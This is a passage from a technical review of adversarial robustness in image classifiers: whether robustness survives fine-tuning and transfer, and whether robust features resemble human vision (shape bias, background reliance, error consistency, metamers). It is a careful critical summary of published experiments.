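Hua and colleagues fine-tuned their robust transformers on unperturbed target images, then tested them under an attack of 8/255. They compared each method's robust accuracy with what the same method reached after adversarial fine-tuning. For the Swin transformer on Caltech-256, training only a linear classifier retained 87% of that accuracy (a robust accuracy of about 47%). Prompt tuning, which adds trainable inputs to each layer of a frozen transformer, retained 22% (about 12%), and updating all weights retained 1% (about 0.5%). The linear classifier's clean accuracy was similar to that of the other methods. On CIFAR-10,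 however, the linear classifier had no clear advantage in robustness and was less accurate on clean images.

Nern and colleagues also fine-tuned their two networks, either directly or after training a linear classifier. Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under the same attack limits as before.

| Source | Target | Linear classifier only | All weights | Linear classifier, then all weights |
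|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

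Full fine-tuning raises the CIFAR-100 network's clean accuracy and lowers its robust accuracy on every target, as Shafahi and colleagues' results suggest it should, but it raises both for the ImageNet network. On Fashion-MNIST, the ImageNet network's robust accuracy rises from zero to 63.5%, even though fine-tuning uses no adversarial images. The original features gave no robustness on this dataset, so fine-tuning must have adapted them to the new images in a way that made them less sensitive to attack. However, the ImageNet results use an attack eight times smaller than the CIFAR-100 results do, so they don't show that robustness to a larger attack would survive.

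### Holding the features in place

Shafahi and colleagues proposed a remedy from lifelong learning, a field concerned with teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones. They fine-tuned all the weights but added a penalty for moving an image's features away from those of the original robust network:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\;\ell\big(z(x,\theta),y,w\big)+\lambda\,\big\|z(x,\theta)-z_0(x)\big\|_2$$

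Here z(x, θ) are the current features, z₀(x) are the original ones and w are the weights of the new last layer. The penalty uses only unperturbed images, so it costs far less than adversarial training. For a robust CIFAR-100 network reused for CIFAR-10, the penalty strength λ controls a trade-off:

| Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |
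| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
| Frozen robust features | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| Frozen standard features | 83.05 | 0.00 |

At λ = 0.005, the network is as robust as it was with frozen features and 7.3 points more accurate, so fine-tuning doesn't have to destroy robustness. But clean accuracy is highest with almost no penalty, where the network has almost no robustness, so the ordinary training loss doesn't favour the robust solution. Fine-tuning seems to gain the last ten points of accuracy by using features that an attacker can change.

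### Features inherited from standard pretraining

Non-robust features can also survive fine-tuning. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18s trained from scratch on a target dataset with ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned. The table also includes a version with adversarial pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. NICO is a set of object photographs, and Alphabet is a set of noisy letter images that the researchers made. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack.

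| Target | From scratch | Standard pretraining | Robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 / 40.23 | 89.78 / 15.70 | 86.02 / 75.44 |
| NICO | 81.29 / 53.45 | 94.27 / 28.33 | 92.31 / 83.93 |
| Flowers | 61.29 / 55.96 | 91.98 / 27.86 | 86.23 / 77.98 |
| Cars | 74.54 / 53.61 | 81.25 / 18.57 | 61.87 / 45.49 |
| Food | 74.52 / 28.24 | 78.93 / 22.30 | 70.48 / 44.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 / 57.33 | 95.54 / 1.34 | 95.78 / 66.10 |
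| Alphabet | 100.00 / 99.92 | 99.94 / 2.90 | 99.94 / 99.31 |

(They give the ℓ∞ limit as 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would let the attacker turn every image plain grey, so they must mean half of one brightness step.)

On Alphabet, standard pretraining adds nothing to clean accuracy and reduces accuracy under attack from 99.9% to 2.9%. To check whether the weakness came from ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations, single patterns that push almost any image towards a chosen class. Patterns computed on the pretrained network also fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch. On Alphabet, a pattern computed on the final fine-tuned network already worked at the start of fine-tuning. The network therefore probably inherited the features that the pattern exploits rather than learning them from the letters.

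If non-robust features can last through full fine-tuning, robust ones may too. The last column of the table is consistent with this, since robust pretraining gives much higher accuracy under attack than standard pretraining on all seven targets. But some of that difference comes from the non-robust features that the robustly pretrained network didn't inherit. A network trained from scratch has no ImageNet features, yet on Flowers, Cars and Alphabet it keeps about the same share of its correct answers under attack as the robustly pretrained one. On Pets, NICO and Food, the robustly pretrained network's share is over 20 percentage points higher, which is better evidence that it inherited robust features.

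The attack is also very weak. When the limit was four times larger, the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.14%. At the original limit, a stronger combination of attacks reduced it from 57.33% to 18.61%. The robustly pretrained networks might also lose much of their apparent robustness under these tests.

### Robustness to noise and blur

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, reported that networks made robust on ImageNet did not retain that robustness on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning. They studied robustness to common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, not to adversarial attacks. The robust networks in their CIFAR-10 test were ResNet-50s trained with data augmentation (ANT for one, DeepAug and AugMix for the other) rather than adversarial training. After fine-tuning, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost the smallest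 share of its accuracy to corruption.

Frozen features did preserve this kind of robustness. In object detection on COCO, the standard network lost 36.1% of its score under noise, while the two robust networks lost 21.9% and 16.4%. The robust networks also kept an advantage over the standard one in detection and segmentation after full fine-tuning, so the failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't generalise to every target.

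Yamada and Otani used adversarially trained ResNet-50s only for detection and segmentation. Among networks trained with ε of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, the one with 0.1 lost the least to corruption on ImageNet but the most on both target tasks. They concluded that adversarial pretraining doesn't help robustness transfer. Their results support the narrower conclusion that resistance to corruption on ImageNet didn't predict resistance on the target tasks. Networks with larger ε lost a smaller share of their target scores to corruption, but their clean scores were also lower.

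### Staying robust without changing any weights

In-context learning lets a model predict the label of a new input from a few labelled examples supplied with it. The model's weights don't change, so adapting to the task can't erase its robustness as fine-tuning can. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that adversarial pretraining can make such a model robust on tasks it has never seen, even when all the examples it receives are unperturbed.

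Each task in the theory has two classes, and an input with label y = ±1 is

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The averages μ and covariances Σ are the same for all tasks, but each task has its own random rotation U. The model must work out from the examples which directions matter. If the features vary independently, the best classifier under an ℓ2 attack gives feature i the weight

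$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where λᵢ is the feature's variance and τ is a number that grows with the attack limit, starting from zero.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 10, so the second feature gets ten times the weight of the first. This classifier is right 92% of the time on clean inputs and about 1% of the time under an attack of length 0.51. For an attack of this length, τ is 1 and the best weights are 0.50 and 0.10. With these weights, the classifier is right 85% of the time on clean inputs and 69% of the time under attack.

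With T pretraining tasks and N examples per task, the robust error of the adversarially pretrained transformer exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times (1/√T + 1/N), with high probability. A standard transformer keeps a fixed excess error even with unlimited tasks and examples, as long as the informative features have at least two different variances. A transformer can infer the rotation from clean examples, but it can learn how strong an attack to expect only from adversarial pretraining.

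Here the model transfers a robust way of weighting whatever features it finds. It doesn't transfer a fixed set of robust features, because the useful directions are new in every task. In the ResNet experiments, by contrast, the question is whether particular features survive.

The proof covers only Gaussian data with shared averages and covariances, and only transformers with simplified linear attention and enough layers. It also assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Kumano proved this for gradient-based training only in the case of a two-layer model with one trainable matrix.

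Experiments with ordinary six-layer transformers gave similar results on real images. On two-class tasks built from unseen Caltech-256 classes, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. Robustness carried over to new classes on both datasets.

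### An accuracy gain without the robustness

Nern and colleagues' robust ImageNet network reached 98.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning, but a perturbation of one brightness step per pixel reduced this to 38.4%. In Salman and colleagues' study, the best robust network reached 98.70% and the best standard one 97.72%. The two studies used different training procedures, so the comparison is rough, but Nern and colleagues' network seems to have kept the usual gain over standard networks while being easy to attack.

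In Zhang and colleagues' networks, robust pretraining also improved accuracy under attack on all seven target datasets, but it improved clean accuracy only on CIFAR-10, by 0.24 points. On Cars, the robustly pretrained network was 27 points more accurate under attack and 19 points less accurate on clean images. If robust features that survive adaptation raised clean accuracy, the two kinds of accuracy should rise together more often.

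One explanation for the gain is that the robust features remain and fine-tuning adds non-robust ones beside them, as in the example with A and B. Another is that robust pretraining provides a better starting point. Fine-tuning could then replace many of the original features and still reach a more accurate solution than it would have from standard weights. Utrera and colleagues found that robust models learn faster, and the gap shrinks as target data increase. Both results fit the second explanation well, but neither rules out the first.

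Adversarially training a linear classifier on the fine-tuned features would help determine whether the adapted model still relies on robust features. If this classifier were much more robust than one trained the same way on a fine-tuned standard network, robust features would still be present. Showing that they cause the gain would also require removing them from the fine-tuned network and measuring how much clean accuracy it loses.

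## Are the features closer to human ones?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more like people in some ways and less like them in others. Pictures generated from a robust network's features are easier to recognise than those from a standard network, and robust networks depend less on texture. But many of them depend more on the background of a photograph, and their mistakes still differ from people's. None of these changes is reliably associated with better transfer.

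"Human-aligned" can mean that a network's features look meaningful to a person who sees pictures of them. It can also mean that the network uses the cues people use, such as an object's shape, or that it behaves like a person, misclassifying the same images or treating the same images as equivalent. A network can meet one of these standards and fail the others. It might have a feature that anyone would recognise as grass and use it to label cows. Transfer accuracy doesn't measure any of the three, because it only counts correct labels.

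### Pictures of features

Engstrom and colleagues called robustness a prior because adversarial training forces a network to ignore a set of changes to its input that the experimenter chooses. If people ignore those changes too, the network comes to share one of their invariances. The researchers expected this shared invariance to push the network towards features like the ones people use. They compared robustness to convolutional layers, which build in tolerance to shifts in an object's position.

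They tested the idea on ResNet-50s trained on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and altered the first until its last-layer features R came as close as possible to those of the second:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard network, the altered photograph usually still looked like x₁, even though its features nearly matched those of x₂. With a robust network, the altered photograph looked like x₂, even when x₂ was a structured random pattern instead of a photograph.

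When Engstrom and colleagues limited the length of δ, they could still bring the standard network's features close to the target. They could not do this with the robust network until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. Adversarial training therefore affected how the network responds to large changes as well as to the small ones it was trained on.

Engstrom and colleagues also visualised single features. Starting from a photograph or from noise, they adjusted the pixels to make one coordinate of R as large as possible. The resulting patterns looked meaningless for standard networks but were recognisable for robust ones, and included stripes and red limbs. In robust networks, the same coordinate produced the same pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most strongly also contained that pattern. The researchers did this without adding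 constraints, such as a preference for natural-looking images. Such constraints can produce clearer pictures from standard networks, but the pictures then partly reflect the constraints.

Part of the contrast follows from robustness. If small changes to an image can't change a feature much, then making that feature large requires a change big enough for people to see. But that change could have been a meaningless blotch, so the appearance of stripes and limbs is a real finding. The evidence is mostly example pictures, judged by the viewer's impression rather than by ratings from a panel. A picture that activates a feature most strongly also doesn't show how the network uses that feature to classify an ordinary photograph.

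Utrera and colleagues reported that the recognisable features persist after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. But they retrained only the final layer and visualised the frozen layer before it, where the features could hardly have changed. The result therefore doesn't show whether the features persist after deeper fine-tuning.

### Learning from similar examples

Utrera and colleagues also argued that people learn new concepts from similar-looking examples, and tested whether robust networks do something comparable. They fine-tuned three blocks of a standard and a robust ResNet-50 (ε = 3) on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images. For each test image, they looked for the training image that most influenced the prediction.

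Influence here means how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more. Retraining the network once for every training image would take too long, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

$$-\,g_{\text{train}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{test}}$$

Each g is the gradient of the loss on one image with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a network with a single weight, if H is 2, g_train is −1 and g_test is −3, the influence is −1.5. Both losses fall when the weight increases, so giving the training image more importance also lowers the loss on the test image.

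The most influential training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard network. At least three of the five most influential images had the same label as the test image in 77.3% of cases for the robust network and 53.8% for the standard one. For a test image of a blue car, the most influential image was a similar blue car in the robust network and a red truck in the standard one. Utrera and colleagues concluded that robust networks classify images as a person would, through similar-looking examples.

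The percentages support a weaker conclusion, because they measure whether labels match, not whether images look alike. Any car counts as a match for any other car, whatever its colour or angle, and a network could group cars using features that no person would recognise. Utrera and colleagues point out that influence is closely related to a measure of how similarly the network represents two images. On that reading, the robust network places images with the same label closer together after fine-tuning.

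Better learning from a small sample could produce the same pattern. Utrera and colleagues argue that the difference in accuracy, 87.56% for the robust network against 83.77% for the standard one, is too small to explain a 23-point gap in how often the labels match. But they didn't compare networks of equal accuracy, which their other results would allow. The standard network reaches 87.28% with 6,400 images, almost the same as the robust one with 3,200. If the standard network's most influential images still had the wrong label far more often than the robust network's, accuracy could not explain the gap.

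### Shape and texture

People tend to recognise objects by shape, while standard ImageNet networks lean towards texture. Stylized ImageNet separates the two cues by keeping the shapes in ImageNet photographs and replacing their textures. Without any further training, Utrera and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the standard one 11.4%. The robust network kept about 35% of its ordinary ImageNet accuracy, and the standard one 15%. After fine-tuning on Stylized ImageNet, they scored 64.2% and 36.1%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this involved three blocks or only the last layer.)

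These scores are good evidence that robust networks rely less on texture, although the robust network still got four out of five stylised images wrong before fine-tuning. Utrera and colleagues also cite the robust network's 4.6-point lead on blurred versions of Caltech-101. That result is less informative about shape, because blurring removes fine detail from outlines as well as textures.

Training on stylised images does not produce the same kind of network as adversarial training. Utrera and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s without adversarial perturbations and then attacked them on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

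| Training images | Accuracy, attack limit 3/32 | Accuracy, attack limit 3/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 39.6 | 25.5 |
| Both | 53.9 | 38.5 |

Adding stylised images to the ordinary ones slightly raised accuracy under attack. Training on stylised images alone lowered it, perhaps because that network was worse at classifying ordinary photographs even without an attack.

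Salman and colleagues tested whether ignoring texture is enough to improve transfer. They compared robust networks with networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, and the robust ones transferred better to every dataset they tried. Relying on shape rather than texture therefore can't fully explain the gain. It could still contribute, because stylised images lack natural textures, and a network trained only on them may perform worse on ordinary target photographs as a result. A fairer comparison would use a network that had learned from natural photographs to rely on shape.

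A model can also rely less on texture without becoming more human-like. People favour shape over texture when the two conflict, but they can still use texture to tell knitted cloth from woven cloth. On DTD, a texture dataset, Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 (ε = 3) scores 8.6 points lower than the standard one when the features are kept fixed. Adversarial training seems to have made texture harder to use, even for a task that depends entirely on it.

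### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

Ilyas and colleagues define a robust feature as anything that predicts the label and survives the allowed perturbations. The definition doesn't refer to people or objects, so a coincidence in the training data can qualify. For example, Terzi and colleagues noticed a link between the colour green and the class "frog" in CIFAR-10. A CIFAR image has 1,024 green values, and an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1 can shift their average by only 0.03, or eight brightness steps. The overall colour of a pond or a lawn easily survives that shift, so adversarial training does little to discourage a model from using it.

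Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, deliberately created a similar correlation. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five of the classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate their ResNet-18s were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. So a feature unrelated to the object can make a classifier more robust.

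They also showed mathematically why adversarial training might encourage such features. In their model, a linear predictor with weights θ estimates a number from several inputs. Some inputs are core features, which determine the answer, and others are spurious features, which only correlate with it. If an attacker can change the inputs by up to ε in the ℓp norm, the average squared error becomes

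$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the squared error without an attack, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The last term measures the size of the weights. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is their Euclidean length, and for an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose an object feature and a background feature both equal the right answer in the training data. A predictor can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each. Both choices predict equally well without an attack. The damage an ℓ2 attack can do is proportional to the length of the weight vector, which is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so using the background makes the predictor more robust. The damage an ℓ∞ attack can do is proportional to the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases, so using the background doesn't help.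 But if the background feature is three times as large, a weight of one third on the background alone gives the right answer, and an ℓ∞ attack can do only a third of the damage.

If the background changes to indicate the opposite answer, the predictor that uses only the object is still right, but the one that weights the object and background equally outputs zero.

Moayeri and colleagues looked for this effect in twenty robust ResNets, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five values of ε in both norms. They first used ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other from a random image. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures reliance on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger drop than the standard networks. A ResNet-50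 trained with an ℓ2 limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

Moayeri and colleagues tested fixed-feature transfer on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds and the background fits the bird in 95% of the training images. They trained a linear layer on frozen features and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than the standard network's for all ten ℓ2 models and six of ten ℓ∞ models. In both experiments, the gap grew almost steadily with ε.

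The mechanism in the linear model may not explain this reliance on the background. Robust networks with a large ε also distinguish bird species poorly, so the linear layer may rely on the background because the bird features are poor. Either way, the new classifier uses the bird less and the background more, which is the opposite of what features closer to human ones should produce.

Two further tests support this, with some exceptions. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much each hurt performance. In ℓ2 models, sensitivity to the object fell relative to sensitivity to the background as ε rose. In ℓ∞ models, this happened on only one of two datasets. They also tested networks on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. Robust networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on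 ObjectNet than standard networks did, but both kept about the same share on noisy and blurred ImageNet photographs. ObjectNet also changes the angle of the object, so backgrounds may not account for the whole loss.

### Do they make the same mistakes as people?

Comparing errors tests behaviour directly, because a network that processes images as people do should get the same ones wrong. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared people with many kinds of network, including adversarially trained ones, on distorted and unusual images. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the datasets, but networks and people got different images wrong. In many cases, networks trained on ten to a thousand times as many images made errors closer to people's, so adversarial training isn't the only possible way to make networks behave more like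 people.

The usual measure, error consistency, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If c is the share of images on which a person and a network are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected from their accuracies alone, then

$$\kappa=\frac{c-e}{1-e}$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail on the same images. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) gives this score, multiplied by 100, for three ResNet-18s. The table also shows their accuracy on some of the seventeen sets of altered images. Each cue-conflict image shows an object with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and the shape's class counts as the right answer.

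| Test | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 69.79 | 53.12 | 52.49 |
| Cue conflict | 19.61 | 44.30 | 42.27 |
| Silhouettes | 41.88 | 61.25 | 56.88 |
| Edge drawings | 18.12 | 27.50 | 26.88 |
| Sketches | 59.00 | 51.12 | 50.88 |
| Changed contrast | 71.88 | 27.50 | 23.62 |
| Random pixel noise | 34.22 | 20.78 | 18.83 |
| Average of all 17 sets | 51.00 | 47.60 | 47.50 |
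| Error consistency with people | 18.60 | 22.80 | 22.60 |

The robust networks are much better on silhouettes and cue conflict, which supports the other evidence that they rely more on shape. But they lose more than 40 points when the contrast changes, even though the shapes are still there. Low contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, perhaps to sizes that a robust network is trained to ignore. The networks' preference for shape is therefore only partly like a person's, because it depends on strong contrast.

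Error consistency rises by about four points but stays far below 100. Some of that rise may come from the robust networks' lower accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 80% of images and agrees with a network on 64%. If the network is right on 60%, chance agreement is 56% and error consistency is 18. If the network is right on only 50%, chance agreement is 50% and error consistency is 28, even though the two still agree on 64% of images. The study also lists a second consistency score, apparently the uncorrected rate of agreement. It was 63.9 for the standard network and 63.7 and 63.3 for the robust ones, so there is little sign that the robust networks agree with people more often.

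### Images that a network can't tell apart

Engstrom and colleagues' inversion experiments suggest a stricter test, in which people have to identify the resulting image without seeing the original. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test. A model metamer is an artificial image that an algorithm adjusts until it produces the same activations in one layer of a network as a real photograph. From that layer onwards, the network processes the two images identically. If people share the network's invariances, they should see the same object in both.

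*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the results of Feather and colleagues, who made metamers from more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories, where guessing would give about 6% accuracy. People could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from late layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. They then tried several changes to training, including self-supervised learning, stylised images, low-pass filtering and adversarial training. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise than any of the other changes did, but it didn't close the gap between the networks and people.

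This is the best evidence that adversarial training brings features closer to human ones, because people judged the images. It also shows a limit of treating robustness as a human prior. Adversarial training directly penalises the network for responding differently to adversarial examples, which look unchanged to a person. It has no direct penalty for metamers, which the network represents in the same way but a person sees as different. A network that gave every image identical features would be perfectly robust and would share every human invariance, but all images would be metamers of one another. Training the network to classify ImageNet rules out this extreme, but only makes it keep the information that separates ImageNet's classes.

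Two papers from 2025 suggest that metamers may make standard networks look less human than they are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free method called SnS to find invariant images that are much further from the original photograph than metamers are. For the late layers of a standard network, other networks identified the SnS images far more accurately than they identified metamers. The observers were networks, however, and people might not have recognised the same images.

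*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers from a single network are unrecognisable. But an algorithm that matched the activations of several networks, switching between them every few steps, could produce natural-looking, recognisable images. This worked for groups of standard networks as well as robust ones. Metamers may therefore look like noise partly because of quirks specific to one network. Standard networks seem to share some recognisable invariances even without adversarial training.

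### Human likeness and transfer across ε

The available evidence suggests that human likeness and better transfer are separate effects of adversarial training, or at least that neither depends closely on the other. The most direct evidence comes from the three ResNet-18s in the error comparison. They are very probably three of Salman and colleagues' networks, because their ImageNet accuracies match to the second decimal. The ℓ2 model is the one with ε = 3, and its fixed-feature transfer scores are known.

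That network relies more on shape than the standard ResNet-18 does, and its error consistency with people is higher. With the same features, and so the same degree of human likeness, it gains 15.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.3 on CIFAR-100 but does worse than the standard network on all ten other datasets. Its average score on those ten is 56.4%, compared with 65.0% for the standard network.

Transfer accuracy also doesn't consistently follow two signs of how human-like the features are as ε grows. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2022) reports that images are easier to reconstruct from the features of more robust networks, which is one sign that those features are more meaningful. Reliance on backgrounds also tends to grow with ε, which makes the networks less like people. But accuracy on most of Salman and colleagues' targets outside CIFAR peaks at a small ε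 and then declines.

The robust ResNet-50's lead on all the shrunken datasets is consistent with the argument that human-like features help, but that the loss of fine detail hides the benefit on most targets. Lower dependence on detail would also explain the lead, whether or not the features are human-like. Nor is that lower dependence a particularly human trait, since people use fine detail to tell dog breeds apart. A network that can't do so is less like them in that respect, even if its features look recognisable.

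Salman and colleagues' ten ResNet-50s would allow a better test because they differ only in ε. Researchers could measure the error consistency of each network and the recognisability of its metamers, then compare the results with its transfer scores. The network trained at ε = 0.1 already has 5.7 points higher fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the standard one. If it were no more like people than the standard network, human likeness could not explain that part of the gain. Utrera and colleagues' noise-trained network would also be useful to test, since it transfers better than a standard network even though it was not adversarially trained. If people found its metamers as hard to recognise as those of a standard network, better transfer would not require more human-like features.
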